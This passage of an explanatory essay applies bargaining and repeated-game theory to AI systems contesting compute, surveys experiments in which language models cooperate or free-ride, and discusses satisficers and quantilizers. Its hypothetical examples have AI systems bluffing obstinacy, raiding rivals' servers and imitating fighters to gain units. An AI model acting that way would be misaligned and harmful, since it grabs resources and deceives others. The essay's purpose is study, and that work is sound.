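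Each must then decide how long to hold out. For each day it waits, B loses 1% of the 40 units it could have by giving in, or 0.4 units. If A gives in first, B gets 60 instead of 40, a gain of 20. B's expected gain from waiting another day equals its loss when A has a 2% chance of giving in that day, because 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. B would always wait if that chance were higher and would give in at once if it were lower. In equilibrium, each side gives in at random at this rate, so half of all disputes last more than 17 days.

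Only rational systems ever concede, so each day without a concession makes it more likely that the other side is obstinate. After about 150 days every rational system has conceded, so any two systems still holding out are both obstinate and will never agree. This happens in one meeting in 400.

A rational system does no better on average by holding out than by accepting 40 on the first day. These are the expected payoffs, with A's first, when both systems are rational but each is unsure of the other:

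| | B imitates an obstinate type | B reveals that it is rational |
|---|---|---|
| **A imitates an obstinate type** | 40, 40 | 60, 40 |
| **A reveals that it is rational** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

A system never loses by pretending to be obstinate and gains 10 units if the other side doesn't, so both pretend. Neither then has a reason to yield first, and the delay wastes value equal to 20 units of compute, leaving each with 40 instead of 50. When only one side can seem obstinate, the other yields immediately and nothing is wasted, although the split is unequal. A few irrational systems create the problem, but most of the waste comes from rational ones making their best choices, so this is mainly calculated conflict.

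Abreu and Gul also found that delay disappears as obstinate types become extremely rare. The example above doesn't show this because its two systems are exactly matched. Suppose instead that each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 2% for B and only 1% for A. B then gives in immediately with probability 78% if 5% of systems are obstinate, 90% if 1% are, and 99% if one in 10,000 is. When obstinate systems are rarer, a bluff has to last longer to be convincing, so the less patient side is more likely to give in at once. If bargainers can imitate many different demands, their shares become inversely proportional to their impatience as obstinate types become extremely rare. A would get two-thirds of the compute here, and two equally patient systems would split it evenly. If half of all systems were obstinate, however, a quarter of meetings would never end in agreement.

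### Systems that are hard to read

Abreu and Gul's argument applies to AI systems if some of them have demands they can't lower, such as a minimum set by their owners, and others can't tell which ones do. Flexible systems could then benefit from pretending to be rigid, and a few rigid systems could cause long delays among flexible ones. Changing the order or timing of offers wouldn't help much. Abreu and Gul showed that these details stop mattering once both sides have made their opening demands, as long as both can make offers frequently.

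Letting systems inspect one another's code would expose bluffs, but it would also give developers a reason to make their systems truly rigid, since only real rigidity would still win concessions. If two such systems each demand 60 units and can fight as well as wait, they end up in conflict, as in the commitment race.

Erratic systems face the assurance problem instead. If a system behaves unpredictably, as a Gemini model did in a crisis simulation by the political scientist Kenneth Payne, its rivals can't count on peace even after meeting its demands. They may decide that disabling it is safer than conceding. McManus's findings about leaders support this concern only by analogy, since AI systems differ from heads of state and their rivals may predict their behavior better or worse than governments predict each other's.

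The harm caused by doubts about a system's rationality also depends on which irrational type the system benefits from imitating. In Abreu and Gul's model that type is obstinate, but in repeated games it can be a cooperative one.

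## Can a small chance of irrationality sustain cooperation?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose A and B now meet repeatedly. In each round, each system can cooperate by leaving the other's servers alone, or defect by raiding them. The payoffs for one round, in units of compute with A's first, are:

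| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 units by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A therefore defects, and B does too for the same reasons. Each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating, so this is a conflict that leaves both worse off.

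### Why a known ending undoes cooperation

Repetition can help sustain cooperation because each side can punish the other later for defecting. Suppose each system cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and each round is followed by another with probability *p*. A expects a total of 3/(1 − *p*) if it keeps cooperating and 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) if it defects immediately. Cooperating is at least as good if *p* is at least 1/2.

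This stops working if both systems know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no future punishment to fear, so both defect. In round 99 each knows that the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two ideally rational systems therefore defect throughout and get 100 units each instead of 300, which makes this a calculated conflict.

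Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, called it disturbing that theory has rational players defect in every round, because in a very large number of experiments players had commonly cooperated for at least some time and earned more by doing so. They showed that rational players might also cooperate if they had a small doubt about each other. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small probability that the other can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. The number of rounds in which either side defects then has an upper limit, which depends on that probability but not on the length of the game.

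### A one-in-ten chance of a conditional cooperator

The argument is simpler with a less forgiving type, the conditional cooperator, which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects in every remaining round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) used this type in a more general proof. Suppose A and B are both ideally rational, but each thinks there is a probability *d* that the other is a conditional cooperator. Neither has defected yet, and *n* rounds remain.

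If A defects now, it gets at most 5 in this round and reveals that it isn't a conditional cooperator. B will then defect in every later round, either because its rule requires it or because B is rational and has nothing left to gain by cooperating. A gets at most 1 in each of those *n* − 1 rounds, so its total is at most 5 + (*n* − 1) = *n* + 4.

A could instead cooperate until B defects, and only then start defecting. If B is a conditional cooperator, both cooperate to the end and A gets 3*n*. If B is rational, the worst case for A is that B defects immediately, which gives A nothing in this round and 1 in each later round, a total of *n* − 1. On average, A therefore gets at least

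*d* × 3*n* + (1 − *d*) × (*n* − 1) = *n* − 1 + *d*(2*n* + 1).

This is more than *n* + 4 whenever *d*(2*n* + 1) is greater than 5. With *d* = 0.1, cooperating is better for A whenever 25 or more rounds remain. B is in the same position, so both cooperate at least until fewer than 25 rounds remain. Their estimates of *d* don't fall during those rounds, because a conditional cooperator would also cooperate in them.

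In a game of 100 rounds, A and B cooperate for at least the first 76, and each can expect more than 250 units in total instead of 100. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they cooperate for at least the first 976. With a smaller doubt, such as *d* = 0.01, the calculation guarantees cooperation only while 250 or more rounds remain. Even with *d* = 0.1, it doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a 20-round game.

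These limits are cautious, and cooperation may last longer. Kreps and colleagues' own limit for tit-for-tat is looser. With the payoffs above and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, their formula rules out defection only while more than 63 rounds remain, and only if the players aren't stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for both. They noted that this limit is loose. With different payoffs, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even when a player is certain it faces tit-for-tat, although such a player should defect only in the last round.

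A and B can cooperate even if neither is a conditional cooperator. A rational system cooperates because defecting would reveal that it is rational. Kreps and colleagues showed that this can happen even when B knows that A is rational, if A isn't sure that B knows. A keeps acting like a conditional cooperator in the hope of fooling B, and B pretends to be fooled because it benefits too. Cooperation breaks down when the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

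Greater transparency between AI systems could therefore remove this source of cooperation. If A and B could read each other's code and confirm that both were ideally rational, they would again defect in every round, unless they could also use that access to make binding agreements.

### Players who ignore small gains or can't count

Cooperation can also last in a game of known length when the players have no doubts about each other. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied competing firms that settle for getting close to their best response. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, they can sustain a cartel for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, the outcome is always close to ordinary competition.

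Suppose A and B both follow the conditional cooperator's rule for 100 rounds of the raiding game. A could gain most by defecting only in the last round, which would raise its total from 300 to 302. If A ignores gains of less than 1%, it will cooperate in that round too. In a ten-round game, the same move would raise A's total from 30 to 32, a gain of nearly 7%, so A would ignore it only if its threshold were much higher.

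The result also depends on when A does this calculation. By the last round, A is choosing between 3 units and 5, and the gain no longer looks small. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) examines a stricter standard that measures the gain at the moment a player departs from its strategy. A system that uses this standard and cares about 2 units will defect in the last round, and cooperation then unravels as before.

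Limited memory has a similar effect on players who do care about every gain. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman kept the assumption that players strictly maximise their payoffs but limited the complexity of their strategies. His survey of later work, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, represents each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the other player's action determines the next state. A conditional cooperator needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

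A machine needs 100 states to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in round 100, because it has to count the rounds. Suppose A has only 99 states and faces a conditional cooperator. By round 100, A's machine must have returned to an earlier state, so if it cooperated in the first 99 rounds, it will cooperate again. Defecting in round 99 would earn it 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating in both rounds, and defecting earlier would earn it less. A therefore gains nothing by defecting, and the same is true of B if it has the same limit.

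Neyman's theorem is much broader than this example, because it also covers machines with more than enough states to count the rounds. Even if the number of states is as large as the square, the cube or any other fixed power of the number of rounds, a long enough game still has an equilibrium with payoffs close to those of full cooperation. The original equilibria return only if the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, and fast enough. Neyman points out that writing down the number of possible strategies in a 100-round game would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. However, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, since two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium.

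According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

### How people play

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the reputation theory by controlling whether subjects could build a reputation and manipulating their beliefs about whether their opponents were irrational or altruistic. The subjects' responses strongly supported the theory's prediction.

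Other studies seemed to disagree about whether people learn to defect earlier as they gain experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one. With experience, average cooperation rose in games of more than eight rounds and fell in shorter ones. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Over time they learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on, which reduced early defections. But once they had learned this, they defected in earlier and earlier rounds, as backward induction predicts.

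Longer games also produced more cooperation. Embrey and colleagues found that the value of cooperation explains this better than the common view that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. A longer game makes cooperation more valuable, while the risk of being exploited once stays the same. When they changed the length of the game but kept the value of cooperation constant, cooperation in the first round stayed about the same. The calculation with conditional cooperators involves the same trade-off, since A risks one bad round for the chance of many good ones.

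Embrey and colleagues found that cooperation can unravel too slowly for an ordinary laboratory session to show where it ends. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues therefore brought the same people back online for 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment played up to 400 ten-round games each, with anonymous partners who changed after every game. Players defected earlier from day to day for about a week, and then the pattern stabilised.

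About 60% of the players gradually began defecting earlier, moving their first defection from round 10 to as early as round 7 in some cases. The other 36 players almost always cooperated until their partner defected, even though they earned less than the rest on every day after the first. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. In a standard learning model, a large enough minority of such people can permanently stop the unravelling of cooperation, even if everyone else is rational. Together, the players earned 84% of the maximum possible, according to a summary in Decision Science News.

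The resilient cooperators weren't bluffing, and they were much more common than the one in ten assumed above. Even so, the games were so short that the calculation guarantees cooperation only in the first four of the ten rounds, given the experiment's payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1 and a 40% chance of meeting a conditional cooperator. Most people cooperated for longer.

This supports the idea that conditional cooperators can keep self-interested players cooperating, but it doesn't show that a tiny number of them would be enough. The players also knew how long the experiment would last and could guess that they would meet the same people again, which may have made them more cooperative. Embrey and colleagues note that altruism and concern for fairness can also produce cooperation in this game, and they did not design their study to separate these explanations. Results from people also don't necessarily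 apply to language models.

### The same doubt can sustain aggression

A and B cooperate in the example because each thinks the other might be irrational in a particular way. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long enough game between two players, a suitable kind of irrationality can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, however small the probability of that irrationality. In the raiding game, each system can guarantee itself 1 unit per round by always defecting, so different kinds of irrationality could support almost any outcome that averages more than that for both.

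Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, but in even-numbered rounds A raids B and B doesn't respond. A averages 4 units per round and B averages 1.5. Suppose also that each system thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will follow this schedule until either of them breaks it, and will then defect forever. If B breaks the schedule, it can expect only 1 unit per round afterward. By the same kind of calculation as before, B does better to keep to the schedule as long as at least 100 or so rounds remain. In a 1,000-round game, B would let A raid it about 450 times.

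The other two routes to cooperation, ignoring small gains and having limited memory, allow about as wide a range of outcomes. Benoît and Krishna (1998) derived the results for players who ignore small gains and for players who are unsure of each other from a single general theorem. When players have limited memory, the range of possible payoffs approaches that of a game that never ends as the game gets longer, as long as the number of memory states doesn't grow too fast.

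Doubt about a player's rationality can also make that player fight. Kreps and colleagues took their method from their work on the chain-store game, which appeared in two 1982 papers, one by Kreps and Wilson and the other by Milgrom and Roberts. In this game, devised by Selten, a chain has branches in, say, 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either makes room for it or starts a price war. Suppose the rival gets 0 if it stays out, 1 if the chain makes room and −1 in a price war. The chain gets 2 if the rival stays out, 0 if it makes room and −1 in a price war.

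If everyone knows that the chain is rational, it makes room for a rival in the last town, where a price war would cost it 1 and there are no later rivals to deter. By backward induction, it makes room in every town, so every rival enters.

Now suppose the rivals think the chain might be a type that always fights. A rival stays out if it thinks a price war is more than 50% likely. In the last town, a rational chain won't fight, so the rival stays out only if it thinks the chain is more than 50% likely to be the fighting type. In the town before that, a rational chain sometimes fights to improve its reputation. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that, after a price war, the last rival thinks the chain is 50% likely to be the fighting type. A price war is therefore twice as likely as the chain being the fighting type, so the rival stays out if it thinks the chain is more than 25% likely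 to be that type. The threshold halves again with each earlier town, to 12.5%, 6.25% and so on.

If the rivals start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the chain is the fighting type, they stay out of the first 17 towns. The rival in the 18th town enters, and the probability of a price war there is 40%. This is four times the probability that the chain is the fighting type, because a rational chain may also fight.

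In these games, the kind of irrationality matters more than its probability. If the probability fell from 10% to 1%, the possibility of a conditional cooperator would guarantee cooperation only until 249 rounds remained, instead of 24, and the rivals would start entering six towns from the end instead of three. In a long enough game, these changes affect only the last part. But if players suspect a fighter instead of a conditional cooperator, rational players imitate aggression instead of cooperation.

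A small chance that the other side is friendly may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might enjoy cooperating when the other side cooperates too. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is like this, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so are outcomes without lasting cooperation. If only one player's tastes are in doubt, both defect in every round. A fixed rule such as tit-for-tat supports cooperation better, because a player following it responds to a defection whether or not that is in its interest. The conditional cooperator's rule does the same, but its retaliation is permanent, so a single accidental raid would end cooperation for good.

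Fudenberg and Maskin still thought the approach could be useful despite their result. If we can say which kinds of irrationality are plausible, we can argue for or against an outcome based on the kind it requires. Tit-for-tat is fairly plausible, since it is simple and won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournament, and Mao and colleagues found that many people cooperate conditionally. A system that raids its partner in every second round seems much less plausible.

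The plausible types may differ among AI systems, because they depend on how developers train the systems. If developers reward systems for outscoring their rivals, which can produce spite, other systems will have good reason to expect fighters. A rational system with no spite could then gain by behaving like a fighter.

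## Do language models cooperate less when they reason more?

Experiments in 2025 found that several language models cooperated much less when they reasoned, but tests of newer models haven't found a general decline. Researchers can test the effect of reasoning by having a model play the same game with and without reasoning first. The intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers are called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to work this way.

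*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game, which is like a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or contribute them to a shared project. The experimenters double the contributions and divide the total equally among all four players. Each contribution of 100 points therefore returns 50 to every player, so the contributor loses 50 and the other three gain 50 each. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if no one does.

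OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of one-shot games when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write a 15-step chain of thought. Five or six steps were enough to cause most of the drop. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer reduced its contributions by 58%.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers with and without extended reasoning. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them up so that the other received 200. These are the numbers of cooperative choices out of 100:

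| Without → with extended reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 usually defected even without extended reasoning.

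### Free-riding in repeated games

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals seem to count only what a group gained compared with keeping all its points, and the most it could gain over ten rounds was 4,000. They therefore mostly reflect how often each model contributed, which was nearly always for GPT-4o and about a fifth of the time for o1.

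In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding (sharing in the proceeds without contributing). As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more, but cooperation in groups with two of each model still ended below 50%.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a 15-round game with seven agents. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group without sanctions or one whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

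The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar earlier experiment. The reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, while no model without extended reasoning ever contributed that little.

However, another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 tokens per round to 41.5 and then 37.0. At high effort, the agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or used sanctions. Under the game's rules, only punishment could have pushed the average that low. The high-effort figures come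 from a single run, while most of the others are averages of five.

### Is defection the wrong answer?

Neither team told the models what to aim for. A player that cares only about its own points should keep them in a one-shot public goods game, because it loses 50 points by contributing, whatever the others do. By that standard, GPT-4o's direct answers were mistakes, and its chain of thought corrected them. But defecting is a mistake for a player that values the others' points at more than a third of its own, because the others gain three times what it loses by contributing.

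The chain of thought may also have changed GPT-4o's goal. In one trial, the last of its five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure its self-interest, although the prompt hadn't mentioned self-interest. A model that switches to a selfish goal while reasoning hasn't necessarily become better at pursuing its original goal.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by including a game in which each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so defecting is always a mistake. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o's stated reason for defecting was that both players had defected in the previous round, so defecting again was probably safer. Three newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3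 and GPT-5.2, cooperated every time.

### Newer models

In the main experiment by de Melo and colleagues, models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. The newer models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5. The sharp drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado found between GPT-4o and o1 therefore doesn't appear between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The newer models were also selective, cooperating in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and 18% with opponents designed to exploit them.

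*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Extended reasoning made little difference to cooperation in the two pairs of models that allow a close comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by only half a percentage point. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

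Trends also differed between developers. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 71.5%, but it isn't strictly comparable with these small models. It played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the small models also played one another.

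Some newer models seem to plan for the end of the game. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. This resembles the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues predicted. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. De Melo and colleagues found that, with generous opponents, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated.

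### Deliberation or training?

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of deliberation, because the two models also differ in their training. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their comparison of older and newer models. In the main runs, they also asked only the newer models to explain every decision, and explaining a choice can change it. With reduced thinking, the newer models still outperformed the older ones in the game where cooperation was always best, which suggests that some of the improvement came from training.

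A cleaner test varies how much the same model deliberates. In such tests, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed little and o3-mini's contributions increased.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran more of these tests on open models, in games of up to 500 rounds. They told the agents to aim for long-term rewards and gave each round a 99% chance of leading to another, so the usual argument for defecting in a one-shot game didn't apply. In one of the games, a trust game, a player gains by handing over resources only if the other player returns enough of them. Given a record of the last 80 rounds of this game, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first.

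That is an extreme case, because Liu and colleagues picked the game with the largest drop for each model. In the other three games, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when given the same 80-round record, even when it reasoned. The low figure also doesn't mean that every defection was a mistake, because once both players are defecting, a player may gain nothing by being the only one to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. When they replaced 78 of the 80 recorded rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, keeping the record the same length, cooperation rose substantially. The content of the record must therefore have mattered, not just its length.

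What a model reasons about also seems to affect how much it cooperates. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With an 80-round record, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. In the trust game, which the training examples didn't cover, it rose from 35% to 100%. The trained model still reasoned before each choice, but 98% of the examples with this style of reasoning ended in cooperation, so the training may partly have taught the model to cooperate regardless of its reasoning.

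### Working out a move or recalling one

A model can write a long explanation for a choice it didn't work out from the details of the game. It may have learned how people usually play, or how they should play according to textbooks. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, examines this possibility using level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about what the others will do. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 players, and so on. The systems that reasoned one and two steps ahead in the commitment race were level-1 and level-2 players.

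One of Teo's tests was a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22. With unlimited levels of reasoning, everyone guesses 0. People's first guesses average about 37.

Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Up to 14 billion parameters, larger models mostly guessed lower, as they would if they reasoned more deeply. The largest model, with 32 billion, broke this pattern by guessing about 44.4 at every randomness setting.

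People tend to contribute less as a ten-round public goods game goes on, but the Qwen models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. The largest model contributed more when the prompt described a game that might continue after each round than when it described one with a known end. But it almost never contributed less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that these models recall a level of reasoning associated with a type of game instead of working through the particular game they are given. This conclusion is based on the models' choices, which can't establish what happens inside them. Teo also accepts that more capable models may reason backwards from the end, as the last-round defections in Affonso's study suggest.

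Teo also found that models trained to follow instructions made larger first contributions than models without that training. Model size had no clear effect on the first contribution, but larger models settled at lower contributions in later rounds.

If models rely on recalled associations, presenting a game differently could greatly change their choices. The same models behave very differently across studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at least 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, but in only 8.3% of Affonso's cooperation games. DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points in Li and Shirado's games, but contributed an average of 14.3 of its 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study. The studies also used different payoffs, opponents and numbers of rounds, so wording may explain only part of this variation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's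 settings and rewrote the prompt as a story for Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, and the contrast between the two models largely remained.

### From free-riding to fighting

A group of free-riders is in conflict in the broad sense defined earlier, since they would all be better off if they all contributed. But free-riding doesn't destroy anything. If nobody contributes in Li and Shirado's game, each player still keeps its 100 points, whereas a fight between A and B destroys 30 of their 100 units of compute. Li and Shirado observed that o1 withdrew from helping others but didn't become openly hostile. It also punished them less often than GPT-4o did.

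Some of Affonso's other games are closer to the dispute over compute. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand a smaller share in bargaining games. In a set of games that included two versions of Chicken, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking, although cooperation rates varied widely across models. A model's readiness to free-ride is therefore weak evidence about whether it would make incompatible demands or risk a collision.

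## Does accepting "good enough" make agreement easier?

Several of the fights in the compute example start because a system that could safely have had 50 or 55 units tries for more. A satisficer has less reason to do this because it accepts any amount above its threshold.

Simon set out the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He saw no evidence that people can do the calculations that standard economic theory expects of them when choices are complex. In one of his examples, a man selling a house regards any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but if he has to answer each offer before he sees the next, he may take the first one that is high enough. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves could go about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer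 than 100 of these sequences.

### Slack between two thresholds

Suppose A will accept 40 or more of the 100 units and B will accept 45 or more. Any split that gives A between 40 and 55 satisfies both, which leaves 15 units of slack (100 minus the sum of the two thresholds). If A instead insists on 60 and B on 55, the thresholds add up to 115 and no split satisfies both, although the bargaining range hasn't changed.

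With thresholds of 40 and 45, A and B reject some offers that ideally rational systems would accept, since those systems would take anything above 35 to avoid a fight. Satisficers are more peaceful only because they stop asking for more once they have enough. When A doesn't know B's costs, an ideally rational A runs a one-in-five risk of war. A satisficer that asks only for its threshold avoids that risk if the threshold is 55 or less. With a threshold of 60, it runs the same risk and gets less than the ideally rational system when B accepts.

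Satisficing can also prevent a commitment race. One of Simon's rules is to look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A system that binds itself to demanding 60 units gets either 60 or a fight, while a system that stays free gets 50 or 40. If A is satisfied with 40, it stays free, because only that guarantees a satisfactory result. Two such systems never fight each other, whereas two ideally rational ones fight 44% of the time. If A needs at least 45, neither action guarantees a satisfactory result, so the rule doesn't select either. Simon thought that people lower their aspirations when they have trouble finding something satisfactory, and a system that did the same would soon settle for 40.

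### Different ways to want 60 units

People use "satisficer" for several different agents, and readers argued at length about the definition under Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose A wants 60 units, B offers 45, and the only alternative is a fight. If A wins the fight, it has 85 units left after its losses. If A loses, it is down 15. Four versions of A would compare the options like this:

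| What A does | Accepting 45 | Fighting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its expected units | 45 | 35 | Accepts |
| Maximises its chance of getting at least 60 | 0 | 0.5 | Fights |
| Maximises its expected units, but doesn't value any above 60 | 45 | 22.5 | Accepts |
| Takes any option with an expected value of at least 60 | 45 | 35 | Neither is good enough |

The second version turns down a sure 45 because anything short of 60 is worthless to it. This needn't be a mistake in reasoning, since, as one commenter pointed out, the agent is maximising a value that is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. If B has the same aim, no split can satisfy both systems, and a fight gives each a 50% chance of reaching 60. Tossing a coin to decide who gets 60 and who gets 40 would give them the same chance without destroying 30 units, but neither system would prefer it to fighting.

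The third version is more peaceful than an ideally rational system that values every unit equally. It values victory at 60 instead of 85 but considers defeat just as bad, so it will accept any share above 22.5. If B values units the same way, the bargaining range grows from 30 units to 55. This is a form of risk aversion, which Fearon noted makes more deals acceptable.

The fourth version has no rule for what A should do if no option is good enough, or if several are. If A's threshold were 30, accepting 45 and fighting would both be good enough, so A might fight even though it had a satisfactory offer. A low threshold therefore makes a system peaceful only if the system also has a reason to choose the peaceful option.

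### Sampling from what trusted negotiators do

A quantilizer chooses among good-enough actions by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, the trusted distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The system could then outperform a typical person while rarely doing anything a person would find bizarre.

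Suppose the trusted distribution comes from human negotiators who start a fight in one of every 10,000 choices, or 100 of every million. Given a million of these choices, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% picks at random from the 10,000 with the highest scores. In the worst case, those 10,000 include all 100 choices that start a fight, so the quantilizer starts a fight one time in 100.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general proof. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, a quantilizer using the top fraction *q* takes *a* with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Its average losses are likewise at most 1/*q* times those of the trusted distribution. If each fight destroys 30 units, the human negotiators lose an average of 0.003 units per case, and the quantilizer loses an average of at most 0.3.

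Developers can also choose the percentage based on the risk they are willing to accept, as Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019). To keep the risk of a fight below one in 1,000, they would use the top 10% instead of the top 1%. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on risk can guarantee a better score. But the limit is only useful if the trusted negotiators rarely fight. If they fought in one out of 50 cases, a quantilizer using the top 1% might fight every time.

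The bound also covers only harms. Suppose human negotiators often make small concessions that build goodwill, and the score counts each concession as a loss but omits the goodwill. The quantilizer will discard those concessions. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score may overstate how good an action is but can't understate it by more than a fixed amount. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, the only approach with a guarantee is to imitate the trusted distribution without selecting the top fraction.

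Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. On all three, the quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the flawed score, but they clearly beat plain imitation on only one. None of these tasks involved bargaining with another agent.

### When the other side adapts

The bound depends on the assumption that an action is as likely to start a fight when the quantilizer takes it as it was when the trusted negotiators took it. This assumption can fail if an opponent responds to the quantilizer's habits.

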